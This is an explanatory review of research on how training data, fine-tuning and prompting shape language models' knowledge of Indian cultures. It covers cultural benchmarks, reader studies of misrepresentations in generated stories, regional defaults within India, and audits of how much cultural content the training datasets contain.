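# How training data shapes a language model's picture of a culture, and how well fine-tuning and prompting correct it

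## What does it mean for a language model to represent a culture?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a vast body of text and uses them to produce new text. People in most countries now use such models to write letters, look things up and draft stories, and much of that work calls for local knowledge, such as what guests bring to a wedding or what a child calls her mother's brother. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers, almost all of which concluded that models did better on Western culture or the English language than on the others under study. None of the papers explicitly defined "culture". Each used something measurable as a proxy for it, such as dishes, festivals or survey answers. A complaint that a model "gets India wrong" can therefore mean several things, and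 fixing one may not fix another.

### Where culture gets into a model

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large, mostly web-based collection. Its picture of a culture therefore depends on how much people have written about that culture online, and from what point of view. Developers can follow this with continued pretraining, further training on a large new body of raw text, for example in Hindi. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of chosen examples, usually instructions paired with answers. It mainly shapes how the model responds, and whether it can also add much knowledge is an open question. Post-training is the usual name for all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning, training on which answers people prefer, and training on reasoning.

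A base model is an existing model that developers adapt to make a new one. Many regional models, which are built for the languages and users of one region, were made this way. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, Sarvam-M, an Indian model adapted from a base model by the French company Mistral.

A prompt, the text that a user types, does not change the model itself. It can only supply information or draw on what the model learned in training. Cultural prompting does this by naming the culture that the model should answer on behalf of or write about.

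Different stages of training can favor different cultural perspectives. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examines an early model from the American company Anthropic. Most of the model's pretraining text was in English, and the people whose feedback trained it were mainly North Americans. The developers then trained it on a short list of written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The team could not tell beforehand how these influences would combine. The model's answers to opinion surveys were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, and the amount of feedback training did not strongly affect whose opinions they resembled. This hints that pretraining had a larger role,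 but the study cannot establish that because it covered a single model and did not vary its pretraining text.

### Practices: knowing facts and applying norms

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede pictured culture as an onion. BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* describes symbols such as words, gestures and objects as the outer skin, heroes and rituals as the layers beneath, and values as the core. Agarwal and colleagues simplify this to practices (what people do) and values (what people believe). Knowing facts about a culture and applying its norms fall under practices, while matching the values people state in surveys falls under values. Writing believable detail in open-ended text requires both, since a story about a family dinner needs the right dish and a plausible quarrel.

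Tests of factual knowledge differ mostly in where their questions come from. For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people from 45 countries and regions to write questions from their own experience, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve a seat (a packet of tissues). Five annotators from the region checked each question, and the researchers kept the 1,696 on which at least four agreed.

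In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected knowledge so ordinary that few people write it down, such as what preschool children eat as a snack. They asked people in 16 countries and regions, including the Indian state of Assam, questions from the same 500 templates, and produced about 52,600 question-and-answer pairs in 13 languages. Some questions are multiple-choice and others ask for a short written answer.

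*SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) covers only India, with 21,853 multiple-choice questions on all 28 states and 8 union territories and on 16 subjects, from cuisine and costume to medicine and nightlife. Its annotators worked from Wikipedia, travel and culture sites and the *Times of India*, and the subjects with the most questions are tourism, festivals and history. Those same pages may well have been in a model's pretraining data. A model could therefore recall enough of what the web documents to score high on SANSKRITI and still score low on BLEnD's Assamese questions, which cover what the web mostly leaves out.

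Knowing a norm is not the same as using it. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, took etiquette norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on community interviews, and had GPT-4 Turbo turn them into 2,633 short scenes. The model under test must judge whether a character behaved acceptably, and the possible answers are yes, no and neutral. In one scene Sarah goes to a friend's home for dinner and starts eating with her left hand. The researchers pose the question with three amounts of context:

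- **Country.** The prompt says only that the dinner takes place in India. The model has to recall that Indians generally consider eating with the left hand disrespectful, connect this to Sarah, and answer no.
- **Value and country.** The prompt adds that people in India respect hygiene in dining. This narrows the search, but the model still has to supply the rule.
- **Rule of thumb.** The prompt leaves India out and states that people in this culture avoid eating with the left hand. Nothing about India remains to be recalled, and the task becomes one of reading and inference.

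This comparison helps show why a model fails. If a model answers wrongly even when given the rule, it has trouble with the inference. If it answers correctly with the rule but wrongly when given only the country, it either lacks the fact or doesn't use it. The best models that Rao and colleagues tested scored below 82% even with the rule and below 60% with the value and country, while people scored above 95% and 90% respectively. However, the human scores come from a handful of graduate students, and the models date from early 2024.

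The "neutral" label also causes a problem. The researchers created neutral scenes by borrowing norms from culturally distant countries, so that the scene would neither follow nor break the norm supplied. In a scene for Mexico, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, while the norm supplied is about compliments on food. The expected answer is neutral, but many sensible readers would call sharing lunch acceptable, and a model that gives that answer is marked wrong. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) audits what the NormAd score measures.

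### Values: matching what people say in surveys

The World Values Survey asks people around the world about religion, family, work and politics. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) reports that the survey and its European counterpart together cover nationally representative samples of adults in 92 countries, and also notes doubts about how well answers compare across countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used answers to ten of the survey's questions, on topics such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride, to place countries on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. India is towards the traditional and survival ends, and the United States is further towards self-expression. Researchers ask a model the same ten questions, plot its answers the same way,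 and use its distance from a country as a measure of cultural alignment.

A point on a map discards the spread of opinion, which GlobalOpinionQA keeps. Durmus and colleagues compiled it from 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question *q* they take the share of people in country *c* who chose each option, *P_c*, and the probability that model *m* gives each option, *P_m*. The similarity of model and country is then the average over all *n* questions:

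S(m, c) = (1/n) Σ_q [1 − JSD(P_m, P_c)]

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and largest when they have no option in common. It increases when a model is too sure of an answer as well as when it leans the wrong way. A model can lean towards American opinion and still be far more uniform than Americans are. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the Anthropic model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the survey, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

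### Believable detail in open text

Most people encounter a model through the text it writes, which can't be checked against an answer key. Agarwal and colleagues cite an Arabic model that linked prayer with drinking alcohol in otherwise fluent text. Only a reader who knows the culture can catch such an error, so researchers ask people from the culture to mark cultural misrepresentations, meaning passages that are wrong, implausible, clichéd or oversimplified. Indian readers have found many of these in generated stories.

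Anthropologists distinguish thin description, which records from the outside what a group of people does, from thick description, which also includes how those people understand what they do. Adilazuarda and colleagues apply this distinction to research on language models. Multiple-choice questions capture thin description, but a good story needs thick description. Open writing is therefore the closest match to the everyday complaint about models, though it also takes the most effort to measure.

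### How far to trust the tests

Nearly all of this research uses a country or a language to represent a culture. Among 90 papers, Adilazuarda and colleagues counted 37 that used region, 35 that used language and 17 that used both. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that a national average hides large differences of opinion within a country. The loss is severe for India. SANSKRITI divides the country by state, which recovers some of the regional variety but not differences of caste or class. Caste rarely appears in the literature because researchers took their list of social groups largely from Western debates about diversity. Even people from the same place disagree about ordinary life. When Myung and colleagues asked five annotators the same question, the most popular answer received an average of 3.16 votes.

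A model's score depends on the format of a question as well as its subject. Chiu and colleagues gave models the CulturalBench questions first as multiple choice and then as four separate true-or-false judgements, all of which had to be right. OpenAI's o1, the best model in their test, fell from 89.6% to 61.4%, while people scored 92.4%. Guessing explains part of the drop. A program that picked the option whose wording was statistically closest to the country's name, without using the question, got 40% of the multiple-choice questions right, where chance gives 25%. Models did worst on questions with several correct answers, such as marking chopsticks but not spoons as eating utensils used in China.

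A model's choices and its writing differ even more on values. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the same models filled in a values questionnaire and completed everyday situations in free text. The median rank correlation between the two was 0.04, or practically none. A survey score is therefore weak evidence of what a model will write in a story.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) challenges the use of survey tests. The researchers put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the layout, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. Answers often shifted by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the countries in the survey. In a separate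 test, GPT-4o rated the lives of some nationalities above others on a four-point scale, but when the researchers added a neutral fifth option, it chose that option every time. They also grouped countries by Hofstede's six dimensions of values and found that one or two dimensions predicted the full grouping little better than chance, for human data as well as for models, which is evidence against inferring a whole culture's values from a few survey items.

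The 0.114 yardstick is probably too strict. A country's answer is an average over many people, and averages differ less than individual answers do, whereas the models in this experiment ran at a setting that returns one fixed choice. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that taking only a model's most likely answer gives wrong estimates of both how well it matches survey data on average and how much its answers vary. But an earlier study of 8,000 questions, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), found models relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. Khan and colleagues do not conclude that tests of cultural alignment are fundamentally invalid.

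Later work suggests that findings about models' distance from a country are more reliable than findings about how models rank against each other. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models the ten map questions. For each model and question, they measured how far the answers moved when they changed the random seed or the wording, and divided this noise by the spread between the models' average answers. Noise exceeded the spread in 49 of 117 cases. A change of tone in the instructions moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some real countries are from each other. Yet all ten models that the researchers could place were in the self-expression half. The two results are compatible because the ratio compares models with one another, not with India. When models cluster in one region of the map, their order is hard to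 establish, but their shared distance from India can still be clear.

Didenko and colleagues come closest to answering Khan's team. They gave 20 models 224 two-option dilemmas, varying the topic and the model's assigned role, and for 11 models they also varied the language and the randomness setting. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. This is only partly reassuring, because the main run never reversed the order of the options and no people took the test. Without human scores, the test can rank models against each other but cannot show which is closest to any population.

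For India, a comparison of two models under identical wording is more reliable than either model's score alone, especially if the researchers rotated the answer options. Agarwal and colleagues asked each CulturalBench question 120 times across all 24 possible option orders. This evens out the effect of order, but their sample is still small, with 46 CulturalBench questions about India and 29 Indian scenes from NormAd.

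## What do models get wrong about Indian cultures?

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Indians who read stories set in their own home towns. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) first asked a small group of readers what was wrong with generated stories about India, and sorted the complaints into categories. A larger group then used those categories to mark cultural misrepresentations in stories by six models.

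### Seven kinds of misrepresentation

The first group consisted of 24 people at one academic institution in India. Nine met in three focus groups, each with members from neighboring regions, and fifteen worked through the stories individually. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written the stories in English, about festivals, weddings, childhood or daily life in the participants' home regions. Participants highlighted whatever seemed inaccurate or nonsensical and explained why. Their comments fell into seven categories:

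| Category | In the story | The reader's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | A family eats khakhra, a Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast | Khakhra is a ready-to-eat snack |
| Unlikely scenario | Decorations fill the streets of Pune for one wedding | Families decorate the venue, not the city |
| Cliché | Filter coffee is a staple of every South Indian household | Many South Indians prefer tea |
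| Oversimplification | The decorative art at a Kolkata wedding is "rangoli" | The Bengali art is alpana, and "rangoli" is a generic label |
| Factual error | A character visits a market called Guntur Uppala Kambam | No such market exists |
| Linguistic error | The narrator's aunt is "Phuphaji" | The word means the husband of one's father's sister |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple is called Father Thomas | A priest with that name would serve in a church |

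Clichés are hard to identify because each detail can be correct. In a story set in Amritsar, characters ate rajma chawal (kidney beans with rice) in the same meal as sarson ka saag (mustard greens) with roti. Both dishes are Punjabi favorites, but people don't usually eat them together. In another story, Rajasthani children went to school in clothes more suited to a festival. Outsiders know Punjab and Rajasthan for these foods and clothes, and one participant concluded, "I would say the writer is not from India."

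Some of the seven categories don't measure cultural knowledge alone. One story misspelled Fergusson College in Pune, a mistake any careless writer might make. Under the second-stage annotation guidelines, clichés, unlikely scenarios and oversimplifications are "not necessarily errors". A total for all seven categories therefore includes grammar mistakes and matters of taste as well as false statements about a culture.

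### How often readers marked them

For the second stage, Bhagat and colleagues hired 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages through AI4Bharat, a research lab at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Each annotator read five stories set in the place they knew best, some in English and some in their own language. They highlighted passages, chose a category for each and wrote a comment. They also rated from 1 to 5 how relatable each story was.

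Six models from 2024 and 2025 generated the 540 stories. The researchers wrote 12 prompts based on the layers of Hofstede's onion, each asking for a story of about 1,000 words. In one prompt, a tourist visits a local family and learns its traditions. In another, a young person is torn between a traditional value and a personal wish.

Annotators marked 2,925 misrepresentations in the stories, an average of 5.42 per story, or about one every five sentences. They marked at least one in 88% of the stories. Stories in Hindi, Bengali, Nepali and Tamil, which the researchers class as mid-resource languages, had 56% more than stories in English. Stories in nine low-resource languages had four times as many as those in English. The nine include Telugu, Marathi and Urdu, which have tens of millions of speakers each. They are "mid-low" in the classification behind these labels, so the result may understate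 the problem for languages with even less text.

Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had a median of one more misrepresentation than stories set in cities of over a million. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased most, while logical errors followed no consistent trend. This is consistent with the models having less information about small towns, because missing facts should not affect the logic of a plot.

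The evidence on language is stronger than the evidence on town size. The researchers compared random pairs of stories, one in a low-resource language and one in English. The share of pairs in which the low-resource-language story had more errors was 48 percentage points higher than the share in which it had fewer. This difference, called Cliff's delta, was only 21 points between small towns and big cities. Annotators also read stories in both English and their own language, which limits the effect of strict or lenient readers on the language comparison. The stories about small towns and those about big cities had entirely different readers.

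The six models differed widely:

| Model | Misrepresentations per story | Cultural items per story | Cultural items per sentence | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 2.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 1.1 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 1.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 2.1 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
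| Qwen3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 1.8 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 1.8 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on nearly every measure. It used the most cultural items, got the smallest share of them wrong and had the highest relatability rating. Aya, which its developers designed to be multilingual and multicultural, did worst on most measures.

Llama had the fewest misrepresentations per story, probably because its stories were shorter. Bhagat and colleagues suspect that it avoided errors by writing generic stories with little cultural content, but Llama used as many cultural items per sentence as Gemini. It also misrepresented nearly twice as large a share of its items.

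The number of errors in a story was only fairly weakly correlated with how relatable readers found it (−0.27). GPT-4.1 and Llama had almost the same rating, although GPT-4.1's stories contained many more errors. A lack of knowledge does not fully explain the errors, since the same models correctly answered most of the quiz questions that the researchers made from those errors.

### The missing comparison with human writers

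The annotators did not read any stories by people, so the 88% has no baseline. They were told to mark anything wrong, awkward, out of place or clichéd, and one mark in 1,000 words was enough to count a story as containing a misrepresentation. Readers with those instructions would surely mark something in many stories by people too, especially if the author had never visited the town.

Some of the prompts also encouraged clichés. One told the model to write about a school celebration and highlight the culture through clothing, food and music. A human writer given the same instructions might well produce clichés too.

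Each story also had only one reader, so nobody knows how often a second person from the same town would have marked the same passages. One annotator objected to dosas at a Tamil lunch because people traditionally eat them at breakfast, but another might not have. Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

The study therefore does not show that models misrepresent India more often than human writers do. Testing that would require local writers and Indians from elsewhere to write stories from the same prompts, and annotators to read the stories without knowing who or what wrote them. The comparisons between languages and between models are less affected because the same instructions applied throughout. Many individual errors need no baseline, since using "Phuphaji" to mean aunt is wrong even if human writers often do it too.

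### Fewer cultural errors in smaller languages

Stories in languages other than English had far more errors overall but fewer cultural inaccuracies. Cultural inaccuracies averaged 0.8 per story in English, 0.7 in the mid-resource languages and 0.4 in the low-resource ones.

The total rose mostly because of linguistic errors, though logical errors also became more common. The stories also contained fewer cultural items, with a median 8 lower than in English for the mid-resource languages and 11 lower for the low-resource ones. Bhagat and colleagues attribute the fall in cultural inaccuracies to this, since a story with fewer cultural items has fewer chances to get one wrong.

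The drop in cultural items is probably only part of the explanation. The models averaged about 69 items per story, so a drop of 11 is roughly a sixth, whereas cultural inaccuracies fell by half. Annotators may have marked a garbled sentence as a linguistic error without checking it for cultural ones. The item counts are also uncertain because GPT-4.1 produced them and may miss more items in Odia than in English. Either way, the lower inaccuracy figure does not mean that models know more about a culture when they write in its language.

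Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, also compared languages, using three storytelling traditions:

- the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, which performers sing beside a painted scroll
- classical Tamil Sangam poetry, which deals with love and war
- Bengali village folk tales

Claude Sonnet and Gemini produced 54 short texts from prompts in English, Hindi, Tamil and Bengali. A separate program turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Rathore then measured how close each text was to passages from the original tradition, on a scale where 1 means identical.

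Stories were always less similar to the reference passages when the prompt was in the regional language instead of English. The score fell from 0.73 to 0.47 for the Rajasthani epic when the prompt was in Hindi, from 0.62 to 0.50 for Tamil, and from 0.67 to 0.39 for Bengali. But the reference passages were English translations, and the embedding program was trained mainly on English and other well-resourced languages. A Bengali story could therefore score lower than an English one that was no more faithful to the tradition. Rathore calls this one of the study's most important weaknesses, and because of it the annotators' judgements in *TALES* are better evidence on the effect of language.

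### Indian names in unchanged scenes

A model can get every item right and still produce a scene that makes no sense in India. Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) tested this in *DIWALI* by asking seven small models to adapt American texts, mostly school mathematics problems, for Indian readers. The models had between 1 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading systems have.

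In one math problem, Billy sells DVDs to eight customers on a Tuesday. Llama 3.1 8B renamed him Rohan and moved the sale to Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. It replaced the DVDs with CDs, although sweets or oil lamps would have suited the festival without changing the arithmetic.

Another problem describes a contest to eat fruit roll-ups, an American snack that comes in a long rolled sheet. The same model replaced the roll-ups with parathas, which are flatbreads, but the contestants still "unroll" them. One contestant's share is two parathas wide and 24 long.

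Counting Indian words does not detect this kind of failure. Sahoo and colleagues compiled 8,817 cultural items from India's 36 states and union territories, then calculated the share of a model's replacements that appeared on the list:

adaptation score = (1/N) Σ I(w)

N is the number of replacements, and I(w) is 1 if the replacement *w* matches an item on the list and 0 otherwise. If a model replaces muffins with parathas, Christmas with Diwali and beer with ginseng, it scores 2/3.

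In tests by Sahoo and colleagues, neither exact-match scores nor automated judges could replace people who know the culture. On the main set of problems, with a prompt in English, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the highest exact-match score, 0.93. Yet five Indian raters gave its texts an average of 0.75 out of 5 for cultural relevance, the lowest of any system. Their highest average was 2.68, for Llama 3.1 8B. Two language models acting as judges gave every system between 2.7 and 3.6.

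The analysis of scenes covers only a few examples, and Sahoo and colleagues tested no large models. The clichés in *TALES* suggest that larger models have a related weakness, since they too can combine authentic details in ways that seem wrong to local readers.

Plots may be even more uniform than details. Rathore cites Rettberg and Wigers's analysis of 11,800 stories that GPT-4o-mini wrote for 236 nationalities. In nearly all of them, the main character resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with a small community. *TALES* cannot show whether models default to this plot for India, because some of its prompts already specify a similar plot, such as a teenager rediscovering their cultural roots.

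In Rathore's study, the generated texts were closer to the tradition in the prompt (0.55 to 0.66) than to the other two (0.41 to 0.56), so the models did distinguish between them. But texts for different traditions were also fairly similar to one another (0.52 to 0.66), which Rathore interprets as partial homogenization. The size of this effect is unclear because Rathore reports no matching figure for the original texts, and short texts by one model on related subjects would resemble each other somewhat anyway.

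### Which part of India stands for the whole

Many of the errors *TALES* reports are real Indian details attached to the wrong region or community. One story presented bisi bele bath, a rice dish from Karnataka, as a specialty of Andhra Pradesh. Another gave a musician in Odisha a dotara, an instrument from Bengal and Bihar. A third used "Deuta" and "Aita" for elders in a Bodo family, but the annotator pointed out that Bodo people don't use those words.

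The models made up other details, such as a Bodo warrior called Ongzo and a dance called Onam Ottam. Bhagat and colleagues did not count how often models used details from another region and how often they made them up.

Borrowing matters because ordinary customs differ so much within India. For *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) put 611 questions about everyday life to five people from each of five regions. They recorded an answer for a region only if at least four of its five participants agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, and they shared the same answer on 52 of those (39.4%). For example, when asked about harvest festival games, participants from South India named jallikattu, in which people try to hold on to a bull, while those from Central India named kite flying.

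The exact percentage is less reliable than the general finding. Five people cannot represent a region of many millions, and the researchers recruited them through an online platform that probably favors English speakers. The scoring was also strict. If one region named silk as the auspicious fabric for a celebration and another named silk and cotton, that counted as a disagreement. But people also disagreed within regions. In the East, four out of five participants agreed on only 54% of the 515 questions in the final test, so even a regional answer leaves out much of the variety.

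Madhusudan and colleagues tested which region models treat as typical. They took 79 questions with at least three different regional answers and removed any mention of a region. One question was about the most common gift to new parents, with jewelry, bangles, clothes and sweets as the options. Eight models, most from late 2025, answered each question 30 times with the options in random order.

An even spread would give each region about 20%. The models chose Central Indian answers 25–29% of the time and North Indian ones 22–26%. They chose answers from the South 17–20% of the time, from the East 13–19%, and from the West 13–18%.

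Giving each region an equal share is a debatable standard. When a question mentions no region, the most common practice in the whole country is a reasonable answer, even though this favors the regions with the most people. It becomes a problem when the user is from Kolkata or Ahmedabad and the model describes a northern custom as Indian without saying that it is regional.

The models did not know much more about the north than about other regions. When the question named a region, the share of fully correct answers differed by only three to five percentage points between regions. The preference therefore seems to reflect what a model assumes when the question names no place. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that it comes from the dominance of Hindi text online and of Bollywood, but they did not test this.

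Sahoo and colleagues found a similar pattern in food. When Gemma 2 2B replaced American dishes, the dishes it chose came mainly from Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Punjab, and none came from the northeastern states. The prompt asked only for an Indian setting, so no single choice was wrong, but a child in Assam or Manipur would find no local food in these problems.

### How well do leading models do?

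Madhusudan and colleagues also asked the eight models for short written answers about a named region. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so this is some of the more recent evidence. Only 13–21% of the answers were fully correct. With half credit for partly correct answers, the models scored 50–53%.

The lower figure understates how well the models did. Only 11–18% of the answers were wrong. The rest were partly correct, and in a sample of 100 such answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 lost credit only because they said too much. When asked which colors people in West India avoid, for example, models correctly mentioned black on auspicious holidays but added points about the new moon, mourning and particular weekdays. Those additions may be true of some people in the region. The models struggled to pick out what local people would mention first, which is a less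 serious fault than not knowing it.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a harder test, with 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 Indian experts who wrote the questions include a Telugu screenwriter, a Malayalam poet and a historian of Bengal. For each question, they listed what a good answer should include or avoid and assigned points to each item. A language model checks each answer against the list, and the answer's score is the share of available points it earns.

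When OpenAI launched the IndQA benchmark in November 2025, GPT-5 led with 34.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 34.3%, according to Adda247's *IndQA*. The scores are low because OpenAI tested each question on its own strongest models, including GPT-4o and o3, and kept only the questions that most of them answered badly. The results therefore don't show that models fail two-thirds of all questions about India. OpenAI also warns that this selection could put its own models at a disadvantage, so the narrow gap between GPT-5 and Gemini can't be used to rank them.

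IndQA is more useful for tracking one family of models over time, and OpenAI reports significant improvement across its own models. But the launch scores are now a year old, and no newer ones appear to be public. Other tests do not make up for the missing scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that India's main model developers have not settled on a common test of Indic languages and report scores on different ones. Most of the published results come from the developers themselves.

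## How much of the training data is about each culture?

One possible cause of these errors is that models learn from too little text about India. Outsiders can rarely check this directly. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) looked at 28 models that can handle an Indian language and found information about the training data for only 17. So researchers audit public datasets, or estimate what a model trained on from what it writes.

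### Cultural content at each stage of training

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) audited datasets from every stage of training. The researchers, from the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, used the company's Command A model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by subject, the place the content concerned, and the kind of cultural content, if any. A sample needed little cultural content to count as cultural. For example, a prompt to add up the costs of an Indian wedding in rupees counted, but "Tell me about Mount Everest" did not.

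| Dataset | Used for | Samples with cultural content | Samples on mathematics or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% | 0.1% |
| Dolci Instruct | Fine-tuning on instructions | 12% | 50% |
| UltraFeedback | Training on preferences | 18% | 9% |
| OpenThoughts | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 0.8% | 93% |

Sahu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the shift towards technical subjects, which rarely involve culture. But the cultural share also fell within subjects. In the arts and humanities, 88% of CulturaX samples were cultural, compared with 49% of Dolci samples. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own cultural share within each, its overall share would rise from 12% to about 26%, still far below CulturaX's 65%.

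Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the method. Command A was given whole web documents from CulturaX but only the users' prompts from the later datasets, and a long page is more likely to mention a festival than a one-line question is. CulturaX also contains only web text, while developers often add code and mathematics for pretraining, so 65% is probably too high for a typical pretraining mix. The figure for Dolci is too high as well, because the team left out its coding and tool-use sections before sampling.

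A fairer comparison is with ShareLM, a collection of real conversations that users donated. Command A again classified only the users' side, and it marked 24% of samples as having cultural content. Cultural content therefore seems to be about twice as common in people's real requests as in the instruction set. This doesn't prove that later training makes a model forget what it learned about cultures, and Sahu and colleagues say they do not know how much cultural knowledge from pretraining survives.

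The labels are rough. Three native speakers labeled 100 prompts in each of six languages, with Chinese in both its scripts. Their agreement on the type of culture, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean, with Hindi at 0.39. Command A's agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 to 0.61.

These scores may understate how reliably the labels separate samples with cultural content from those without. The annotators chose among seven labels, so two people who both saw cultural content but disagreed about its type counted as disagreeing. The percentages in the table depend only on whether a sample had any cultural content, and the paper gives no separate score for that. But the annotators checked only short prompts, so the labels for web documents are untested. Labeling errors might explain the gap between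 12% and 18%, but the gap between 65% and under 1% is too large for that.

### More languages, more places

Adding languages to a dataset did little to raise its share of cultural content. Sahu and colleagues started with the English samples and added one language at a time, from largest to smallest. The cultural share soon leveled off, while the number of places kept rising.

The share of cultural text depends on the subjects and on who wrote the text, so a page about phone repairs is no more cultural in Tamil than in English. But each language has more text about the places where it is spoken. Among the cultural samples in Amharic that Command A could link to a place, 73% concerned Ethiopia. Translation alone doesn't make text more local, since a mathematics problem translated from English into Telugu still describes the same people and objects. By contrast, 68% of samples were cultural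 in the Aya Dataset, for which a multilingual community wrote new prompts.

A few places account for most of the cultural content in CulturaX, and many others rarely appear. The 50 most frequent places include only one each from Africa, South America and North America. Coverage is also uneven within a language. Spain accounts for 32% of the Spanish samples and Mexico for 13%, although Mexico has far more people. Sahu and colleagues expect models to have particular trouble with rarely mentioned places, because much of the text about them is also in languages with little training data.

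### Estimating a model's mix of languages

Most developers don't publish how much of their training data is in each language. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the shares from the models' output. They gave each model only the marker that opens every text and had it generate 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A program then identified the language of each passage. The assumption is that a model without a prompt will produce languages in roughly the proportions of its training data.

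One test used Llama 2, one of the few models whose developers published the mix of languages in the training data. The ranking of languages in its output correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the ranking in its training data. For models from two other families, whose training text is public, the correlation was between 0.61 and 0.71.

English made up 43% of a sample of documents from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that supplies much of the text for pretraining. It made up far more of the models' output, at 92% for Llama 3.1, 78% for Qwen 2.5, 75% for Gemma 3 and 73% for Qwen 3. The two Qwen models are Chinese, and most of the rest of their output was in Chinese.

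Takase and Honda list ten languages separately, none of them Indian. All other languages together made up 15% of the Common Crawl sample, but only 7.5% of Gemma 3's output, 1.7% of Llama 3.1's and 1% of Qwen 3's. Indian languages are only some of these, so their share must be smaller.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A rank correlation only tests whether the languages are in the right order, so the individual shares could still be wrong, and a language detector probably counts computer code as English. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. But the gap between 43% and 73% or more is wide enough to conclude that developers favor English well beyond its share of the web.

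### Is India underrepresented?

Training data that is mostly in English can still contain a lot about India. India was the most frequent place in the cultural samples of both CulturaX and Dolci. Among the English samples in CulturaX, it came second at 8%, behind the United States at 18% and ahead of the United Kingdom at 4%.

India ranks first in CulturaX partly because of the sampling. Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from every other language, regardless of how much text each language had, so a country with many languages gets counted many times. This does not affect the ranking within English or the one in Dolci, where the team sampled evenly.

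The place labels in Dolci have a different weakness, which is that they can count translation requests as cultural content. One of the paper's examples is a request to translate the title of a fantasy battle into Brazilian Portuguese, which Command A labeled as cultural content about Brazil. A request to translate something into Hindi could count towards India in the same way.

Whether India is underrepresented depends on the comparison. India has about four times as many people as the United States, and the English samples contain roughly a ninth as much text about it per person. But they contain a lot about India compared with almost any other country, so a general shortage of text that mentions India is a poor explanation for models' errors.

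But text about India need not come from India. A British travel blog and a newspaper in Pune get the same label if both describe Diwali. Three other studies looked at where web text comes from, each with a different clue:

- **What creators say about themselves.** Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million English-language websites with an "about" page and assigned each, where possible, to the country that the page mentioned most. India came third, after the United States and the United Kingdom. About three-quarters of all the sites belonged to organizations rather than individuals.
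- **Where the server is.** *C4* is an English web corpus that Google made from Common Crawl. In a sample of its pages, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found only 3.4% as many hosted in India as in the United States. This is a weak clue, because many websites use servers in other countries.
- **The web address.** In Common Crawl's statistics for an early 2025 crawl, 0.65% of addresses ended in India's ".in", against 2.1% for the United Kingdom's ".uk". This misses every Indian site that uses ".com", the ending of 44% of all addresses.

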